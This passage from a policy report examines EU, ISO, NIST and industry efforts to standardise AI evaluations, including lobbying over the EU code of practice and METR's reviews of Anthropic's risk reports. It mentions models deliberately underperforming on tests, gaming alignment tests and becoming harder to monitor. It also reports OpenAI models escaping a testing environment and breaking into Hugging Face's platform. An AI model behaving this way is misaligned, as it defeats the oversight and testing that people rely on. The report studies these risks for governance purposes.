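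The campaigners conclude that the Omnibus came from the wish-lists of corporate lobby groups. Their figures show who had access to the Commission, but not whether that access changed what it proposed. The Commission also ran a public consultation and asked a panel of small businesses for their views. With no standards in place and the date approaching, it might have proposed a delay even if no company had asked for one.

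The postponement still changes the incentives of everyone on the committee. Late radio standards cost manufacturers money because they had to budget for outside assessments, but when the AI standards were late, the EU moved the date. A developer that would rather not be tested now has reason to think that waiting will do it no harm, and that another missed deadline might bring another postponement. This can affect how companies behave during the next delay even if none of them caused the first one.

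### Systems sold before the new dates

Some systems may never have to comply with the rules. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its provider significantly changes it. Soares, writing before the final text of the Omnibus, reported that systems intended for public authorities would be an exception and would have to comply by the end of 2030.

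Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software. If a company puts such a system on the market before 2 December 2027, it may stay outside the Act indefinitely, while the same system launched a week later would have to meet every requirement. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this encourages them to launch the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

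How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. AI products change quickly, and a company that replaces the model in its hiring software every year might lose the exemption at the first replacement. But a company that wants to keep the exemption has a reason not to update its system, even when a newer model would make fewer mistakes. Employers could then still be using untested software from 2027 long after the accuracy standard is finished.

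## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

JTC 21's late standards cover high-risk systems such as hiring software. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. Instead, it appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, with help from its AI Office, the unit that enforces this part of the AI Act. The experts heard from developers, governments and campaigners, but didn't need these groups to agree, and no outside party voted on the drafts.

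The code is therefore the best available comparison for JTC 21. The code's drafters and JTC 21 worked under the same law and Commission, and some of the same companies lobbied both. The comparison isn't perfect, because the code's rules on safety testing apply to far fewer companies than JTC 21's standards. The drafters assumed the rules would cover between 5 and 15 companies.

### Ten months of drafting

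In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with the risks of the most capable models (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and developers had their own workshop with the drafters on 23 October.

The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third was due in mid-February 2025 but came out on 11 March (Slaughter and May, *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*). The Commission published the final code on 10 July (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

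The code was ten weeks late against the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, but it was ready 23 days before the developers' legal duties began on 2 August 2025. JTC 21's first standard took effect as a harmonised standard in October 2026, more than 17 months after its original deadline. The whole code took about ten months, only slightly longer than the voting and comment periods alone normally take at ISO.

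The drafting went this fast partly because there was no vote, so when participants disagreed, the chairs could choose a wording and move on. The fixed legal date probably helped too, because a developer that stalled would have faced the same duties without a code to show how to meet them. For the high-risk standards, by contrast, the EU moved the date. The drafters could also borrow from safety policies that the large developers already had. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices.

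The speed put participants with few staff at a disadvantage. They had short deadlines for commenting on long drafts, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council complained to the Commission of a "rushed procedure". Large companies have policy teams for this work, so a fast process can favour them, as a slow one does.

### What the code requires of a test

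The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the code must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
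- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The table sets the chapter against the seven choices that an evaluation standard has to settle.

| Choice | What the code requires | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | The four risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Which abilities to measure for each risk |
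| Tasks | Methods that suit the risk, including open-ended testing | The tasks themselves |
| Effort | At least what relevant attackers could manage | Which attackers are relevant |
| Scoring | Valid and reproducible results | The scoring rule |
| Pass level | Measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers begin |
| Who tests | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | Which qualified outsiders |
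| Reporting | Results, methods and samples for the AI Office | Much of what the public sees |

The code demands much more effort from testers than JTC 21's quality management standard, whose enquiry draft let the provider choose its own methods. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques, adjusting the computing budget and tools and giving the model extra training where this helps. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. A hacking test that allowed the model a single attempt would hardly satisfy these rules if real intruders could try fifty times.

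But the developer writes the scenario that determines who the attackers are. It could describe an amateur who gives up after three attempts, and the AI Office would then have to argue that this is unrealistic. The code is more precise about protecting a model's weights from theft, where it defines a non-state attacker as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros. A similar definition for evaluations would have given developers much less freedom to choose the attacker. The most expensive hacking test in the earlier example, with fifty attempts at each of 100 tasks, cost 250,000 dollars, which is well within such an attacker's budget.

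The rules on testers address several ways a developer can weaken a test. Evaluation teams must get adequate access, which can include the model's internals and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also get enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days, though only as an example, as appropriate for most risks and methods. At the 50 million dollars a week assumed earlier, four weeks of testing could delay 200 million dollars in sales if the developer had nothing else to finish before release. Evaluators and developers can still disagree about what "adequate" access means.

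After releasing a model, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to it and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. The developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

The code is weakest in how it sets the pass level. Developers must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may release the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Two developers could put the same hacking ability in different tiers and both follow the code. Under the second draft, tiers were to be on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, but the final measure on tiers has no such clause.

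The code is likely to stay current because it names no benchmark. It requires state-of-the-art methods, so it becomes stricter as testing improves, without any amendment to the text. But people can argue about what the state of the art is. The code defines it as going beyond "best practice", which means whatever the developers of these models accept as best, so a handful of companies have some influence over the minimum they must exceed.

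### Four provisions, from draft to final text

The chairs explained many of their changes in boxes beside the text, often including the objections behind them. This makes changes to the code much easier to trace than changes to JTC 21's drafts, because JTC 21's working documents are not public.

The rule on testing effort became weaker. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers were to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities for the most severe risks as they put into their leading non-safety projects. The suggested target was 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project, or 33% for lower risks. On the natural reading, a company whose engineers had spent 10,000 hours getting the best out of its programming agent would have been expected to spend about 7,500 hours testing for the most severe risks.

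This yardstick was clever, because developers already try hard when they want a high score, but crude, because hours don't measure skill. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such numerical indicators, told participants not to expect them in the final code, and tightened the reporting duties instead. The final text keeps the second draft's comparison with attackers, but an official has to argue about that comparison instead of checking a number of hours. It isn't clear who wanted the targets removed. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper, but the published accounts of the companies' papers don't mention these targets.

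The rule on outside testers, by contrast, became weaker. Some participants wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that there were too few qualified testers and that the rule might become a system of official approval before release. The second draft partly accommodated them by requiring outside assessment only if the developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

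The third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this change, though it found the draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" overall. Slaughter and May reported that industry groups were still calling external assessments "burdensome" that March. The final code requires outsiders to test a model for systemic risks unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If nobody qualified is found, the developer must treat the missing test as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second draft only required the developer to explain why there was no outside assessment.

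To count as similarly safe, a model must not score higher than the earlier model on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Most new flagship models will fail this condition because they are more capable than the last ones. The exemption has a gap, because a model already on sale when the code came out can serve as the safe comparison even if no outsider ever tested it, provided there is no other reason to think it dangerous.

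The second draft of the code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that every developer had to assess. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that assessing this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The final code mentions non-discrimination only among the examples that developers must consider when they look for further risks.

The companies had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small, old models can also discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, and bias in a widely used model can spread to thousands of products. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are meant to catch discrimination in those products, but neither those rules nor the standard on bias is in force yet.

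The first draft required a company's report to the AI Office to match what the company used for its own decisions. Some participants objected that legal departments would then insist on approving any research into risks before staff could start it. The chairs accepted this and dropped the requirement, asking for the company's reasoning instead. This looks like lobbying that informed the drafters, because a rule that discourages companies from looking for dangers could easily do more harm than good.

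The final reporting rules are still detailed. Developers must describe the tasks, the scoring and how they drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if a model succeeds at a hacking task in one out of twenty attempts, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including a success. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any run that materially affects the understanding of the risk.

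The timing is less satisfactory. The full report is due when the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may submit it up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report that justifies the release but need not contain the evaluation results. If the model's weights are published, the AI Office could therefore receive the results about three weeks after release, when no one can prevent copying any more.

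### The investigation of April 2025

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and lobby papers to argue that large technology companies had structural advantages from the start. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for one another's. During meetings they could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis.

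Sources told the campaigners that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told the groups at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation also raised doubts about the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could compromise the consultants. Kroet (2025) reported in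 *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June.

A Commission spokesperson replied that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels, according to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim that all participants had the same opportunities and channels is hard to believe. In its announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of the member states, although it also said that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

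The model developers had more of the chairs' attention than the other participants did, although they were heavily outnumbered, as Google had complained to the Commission in January. Wavestone didn't answer the campaigners' questions about conflicts of interest and told them it had a right to privacy regarding its customers. The chairs had defended the rule on outside testers in the draft itself, calling it a compromise between developers and those who wanted compulsory testing.

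Meeting developers separately is useful because they know how their models work and may speak more freely about security when their competitors' customers aren't listening. The Commission could have kept these benefits and still published a summary of what each company asked for.

The evidence on discrimination is the strongest in the investigation, because two competitors made the same request in the same words and the requested change appeared in the next draft. This doesn't prove that the request caused the change, since the chairs may have found the legal argument convincing. The campaigners' general conclusion that the companies succeeded in weakening the code fits some provisions better than others. For example, the rule on outside testers became stricter while industry was lobbying against it.

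The pressure continued after the third draft, when the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. In a June opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

### A signature can work like a vote

Developers had no vote on the code, but they could refuse to sign it, and with perhaps a dozen companies in scope, each signature mattered a good deal. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them.

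A developer's threat not to sign the code is weaker than a blocking vote in a committee. If one developer refuses, others can still follow the code. The Act still binds the one that refused, which has to show in some other way that it meets its obligations.

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft later signed, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

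The drafters evidently didn't give Meta everything it wanted. Google had threatened not to sign, but it signed a code that made outside testing compulsory, so its threat was probably partly a bluff. However, Google had won the change on discrimination by then, and nobody can tell whether it would have signed without that change.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office couldn't penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

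The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents developers in the EU. One set of questions covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

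In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

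The only publicly known enforcement so far has been asking questions. Several research and advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote an open letter urging the EU to go further if necessary, including by issuing fines and removing models from the market. They also said that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. This reliance on self-reporting is a serious weakness because the code also lets developers choose the attackers and the pass level. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can repeat a developer's evaluation when it doubts the result.

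The Commission may also have to spend time working out what the code means. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines how to interpret the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The study found the greatest need for clarification in the measure on defining those responsibilities, even though it is one of the most detailed in the code. The provisions on "adequate" access and "relevant" attackers will probably need at least as much explanation. A committee might have settled some of these points in advance if it had argued for three years, though JTC 21's drafts suggest that it would have left many open too.

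### What the code lacks in law

Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. The code's opening section warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer could carry out every measure and the AI Office could still consider its testing inadequate. This makes signing less valuable to a cautious company, although the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

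The code's weaker legal effect has an advantage for the public. If a test that satisfied the code in 2025 turns out to miss a dangerous ability, the AI Office can ask for a better one without first overturning a presumption in the developer's favour.

The Commission could give the code more force by formalising it through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision. It could also request harmonised standards, but that would bring the dispute over outside testers and attackers before a committee that decides by consensus. If the Commission began preparing a request in December 2026 and the work went at the average pace for harmonised standards, the Official Journal would not cite the first of them until about January 2033.

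## AI evaluation standards from ISO, NIST, developers and independent evaluators

The EU code requires state-of-the-art testing, but testers have to look elsewhere for instructions. ISO, government institutes, developers and independent evaluators had published plenty of guidance by December 2026, but very little of it would settle a dispute over whether a particular model had passed.

### The ISO/IEC testing series

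ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. The first part published in its AI testing series, 42119, was ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a Technical Specification that sells for 159 Swiss francs.

SC 42 registered a project on 21 February 2022 under an older number, 29119-11. ISO described that project in the same words as a later draft of the new specification, so the two are almost certainly the same. ISO published the specification on 3 November 2025, more than 44 months later, which is slow for something less than a full standard. Disagreement can't explain all of the delay, because the draft reached the publication stage on 5 August and the last 90 days passed after the experts had apparently finished.

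The specification applies an older series on software testing to AI, and it starts from risks. A tester checking a program that screens job applications, for example, would first list what could go wrong, such as the program rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. For each risk, the tester would then pick a technique, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. Next, the tester would choose a measure, perhaps the gap between the two rejection rates, and decide when in the program's life to run the test.

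This is sensible, and it makes a tester less likely to overlook a whole kind of failure. But two competent testers could follow it and choose different risks, techniques and measures, and the specification doesn't define how large a gap is too large.

SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) called the series "groundbreaking". SGS sells testing services, so it can expect more business if its customers agree. The AI Standards Hub, a website about AI standards, lists part 3 of the series, on verification and validation, as a draft.

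### NIST and the other government institutes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government measurement agency, and its guidance is voluntary. Its AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), drafted guidance on benchmarks (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026, and CAISI doesn't seem to have published a final version since.

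A tester who follows the draft first writes down what the evaluation is for, then picks a benchmark that serves that purpose. Testers can be tempted to run a well-known benchmark first and decide afterwards what the score means. A bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions about loans would learn little from the model's score on a law exam.

The draft deals mainly with what models can do. In its comments, Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. In the banking tests described earlier, for instance, Gemini could solve most tasks but none of them consistently. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights organisations also welcomed the draft and suggested ways to expand it.

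A companion document, AI 800-3, comes closer to specifying a method, but only for the statistics. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions ten times each, and 80% of the 2,000 answers are right. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points either way. But if the model always gets the same 160 questions right and the other 40 wrong, the repeats add no information about how it would do on similar questions, and the margin is about 5.5 points.

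AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions and how much from the AI model's inconsistency. NIST tested this method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A committee could adopt a recommendation like this without deciding which abilities are dangerous.

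NIST has also started testing models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. NIST can keep the tasks secret and replace them without asking a committee.

The world's government AI institutes cooperate in a network called NAAIMES, which finished its first best-practice document in July 2026. UK AISI, the British member, says such documents are meant to support outside evaluators and make their results easier to compare. The first document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to get round a model's safeguards and tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and work through long tasks.

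A test in which a model uses software tools to hack therefore falls outside the document, although many of the document's practices would still help. NAAIMES says that agents raise further questions and refers readers to other guidance. Those questions are a fair reason for a first document to start with simple tests, but regulators worry most about the tests it leaves for later.

### The zero drafts

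NIST announced its "zero drafts" pilot in March 2025 to speed up the development of AI standards and let more people take part. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and then writes as complete a draft as it can. It submits that draft to a standards body as a proposal, which then goes through the body's ordinary procedure.

Starting from a public agency's draft could save time, because committees often begin with no text. It could also reduce the advantage that critics of JTC 21 say a company gets by supplying the first text. Anyone can comment on the outline without paying for a seat on the committee. The committee's members can still rewrite the draft or argue over it for years.

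NIST chose two of the four topics it had first offered, according to a 2026 presentation by NIST. One is the documentation of models and datasets, and the other is testing. The project page shows a draft for documentation but only an outline for testing. The testing draft is to be a general framework, built around requirements that each organisation defines for itself, and NIST says it "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

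So even if the pilot works perfectly, it will probably produce something closer to a process standard than an evaluation standard. Business groups had little reason to object to that. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) praised the pilot's process as a route to voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise.

### What developers have written

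The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical report (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how members use outside testers "where appropriate", for three purposes. If a developer has concluded that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, an outsider could check or repeat the developer's test to confirm the result. An outsider could also design a different test of the same claim to see whether the result holds up. Or a virologist could supply expertise that the developer lacks.

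These arrangements differ greatly in independence. An outsider who repeats a weak test will get the same reassuring result, but one who designs a new test may not. The report leaves the developer to decide which arrangement, if any, is appropriate.

The Forum has also tried to get its members' practices into NIST's zero draft. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and refers NIST to four Forum reports for the contents. The companies that build these models have as much experience testing them as anyone, so NIST should consider the reports. But if NIST copied them, the Forum's members could meet the standard without changing what they already do.

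MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, set up a working group on AI safety in October 2023 and released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. AILuminate sends a model thousands of prompts, some of them secret, in twelve categories of hazard and counts the unsafe replies. The grade depends on how the model's rate of unsafe replies compares with that of reference models. If the reference models reply unsafely to 2% of the prompts, a new model needs a rate below 3% for "good" and below 1% for "very good".

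AILuminate therefore sets the tasks, the scoring and something close to a pass level. This was possible partly because its scope is narrow. It tests replies to single prompts, so it can't show whether a model could use tools to break into a computer system, or whether a persistent user could get past the model's safeguards over many prompts.

Individual developers also publish advice. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports recommendations that Anthropic made in November 2026. Anthropic advises testers to stop treating refusals as proof of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user in crisis. Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, checking AI graders against human experts and recording the set-up so that others can repeat the test. A committee could put most of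 this advice into a standard now, and doing so would make some of Anthropic's own tests harder to pass.

Anthropic also warned that testing can be dangerous. After incidents of its own, it temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the platform of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An evaluation standard would therefore have to specify how to contain the model during the test, in addition to the seven matters described at the beginning.

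### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the developers whose models it tests, though they give it model access and free computing (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Its reviews of Anthropic show most clearly how outside assessment works when no standard exists.

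Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If, for example, the probability of the misalignment is 5% and the chance that the safeguards fail is 40%, the remaining risk is 2%. No standard specifies how a developer should estimate either number, or whether 2% counts as low.

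METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

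The evaluators' reasons matter more than their agreement with Anthropic, because a low rating based on a model's limited abilities won't last if those abilities keep growing.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, but they based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, so outsiders can't check their judgment.

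METR had far more access for a second pair of documents, published on 5 November, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, using internal data and staff interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This time Anthropic removed the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

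The two cases suggest a trade-off between how much reviewers see and how much they can disclose. The October reviewers saw one report and could publish everything they wrote about it, while the November team saw much more but could share less of what mattered. An evaluation standard could ease this trade-off by specifying in advance which facts a developer may withhold.

The November documents also show how much can depend on a threshold's wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall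 rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

### METR's terms, and whether METR is independent

METR has begun to standardise how it reports, which is the part it can control. Its reviews open by stating what the company had the right to remove, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Under the November terms, METR could also disclose whether any finding depended significantly on removed information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement.

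On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and say what they couldn't see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

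Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission to be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties would generally disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

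In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The October review was blunter. This record doesn't suggest that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can criticise a report but can't make Anthropic delay a model.

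A standard for evaluators could set rules on ties to developers, staffing and the right to publish, much as accounting has done for auditors. It is more doubtful that a standard could also specify how to measure misalignment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, doesn't think the field is ready. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she observes that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. She wants investigators to publish as much evidence as they can first. Competitors learn about each other's methods mainly from what is public, so without that evidence they have no common practice to turn into a standard.

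Her argument is convincing for tests of whether a model would try to escape human control, but not for simpler matters such as reporting how many attempts a model was given. It also shows the main drawback of Anthropic's November redactions, which removed the kind of evidence people would need to write a standard.

### The documents compared

The table lists the main documents. Its last column gives the intended users, because there is little public evidence of who actually follows them.

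| Document | Written by | Paid for by | Start and publication | Months | Method or good practice | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | SC 42's experts | Mostly their employers | February 2022 to November 2025 | 44 | Good practice | Companies and test laboratories |
| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI | US government | Start unknown, draft open for comment until March 2026 | Unfinished | Good practice | Anyone who runs benchmarks |
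| NIST's zero draft on testing | NIST, with public comments | US government | March 2025, outline only | Unfinished | Good practice | Standards committees |
| NAAIMES best practices | Government institutes | Governments | Start unknown, July 2026 | Unknown | Good practice, for simple tests | Outside evaluators |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Large developers | The same developers | Start unknown, August 2025 | Unknown | Good practice | Developers |
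| AILuminate 1.0 | Companies and academics | Mostly member companies | October 2023 to December 2024 | 14 | Method, with grades | Developers that want a grade |
| METR's terms for reviews | METR | Donations | Start unknown, October 2026 | Unknown | Good practice, for access and reporting | METR and the companies it reviews |

The table has only two finished documents with known start dates, too few to establish a general rule about speed. They do show that a long process doesn't guarantee precision, since SC 42 took three times as long as MLCommons and specified much less. None of the documents combines speed, precision and independence from developers. The most precise one came from a consortium whose members include companies, while METR, which takes no money from developers, has so far mostly set rules for reporting.

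Legal weight may explain part of the difference. A developer that dislikes its AILuminate grade can ignore the benchmark, so it has little reason to fight over the prompts, whereas an ISO document can end up in contracts and laws. Simcoe found that the internet committees also finished documents faster when nobody had to follow them. If a government made AILuminate compulsory, the next version would probably take longer than 14 months.

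### Developers who ask for rules

Some developers have asked governments to make outside testing compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei says he had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should be able to block a model's release.

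David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He could mean that strict rules would keep out smaller competitors. Compulsory tests can do this because their cost weighs most on small firms, but this plan is aimed at the largest developers. Its waiting period would hurt the developer with the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

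The charge is stronger when it concerns who writes the rules. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, complained that it made it enormously hard for the government to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Supplying the first draft of a law gives a company much the same advantage as supplying the first draft of a standard.

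Even a well-written law passed in good faith would leave open how to test AI systems. If Congress required outside testing today, evaluators would have to choose among the documents in the table, and a developer allowed to choose its evaluator could pick one with an easy test. The EU likewise required accuracy by law and left how to measure it for later.

Voluntary pledges specify even less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Meta's signature is surprising because the company had refused to sign the EU code.

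On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Frontier Model Forum had used the phrase "where appropriate" 15 months earlier. The phrase is too common to prove that the companies wrote the text, but it allows a signatory to decide that a test isn't appropriate. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already signed the EU code, which requires outside testing except in listed cases.

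## Procedures that could make standards faster or more independent

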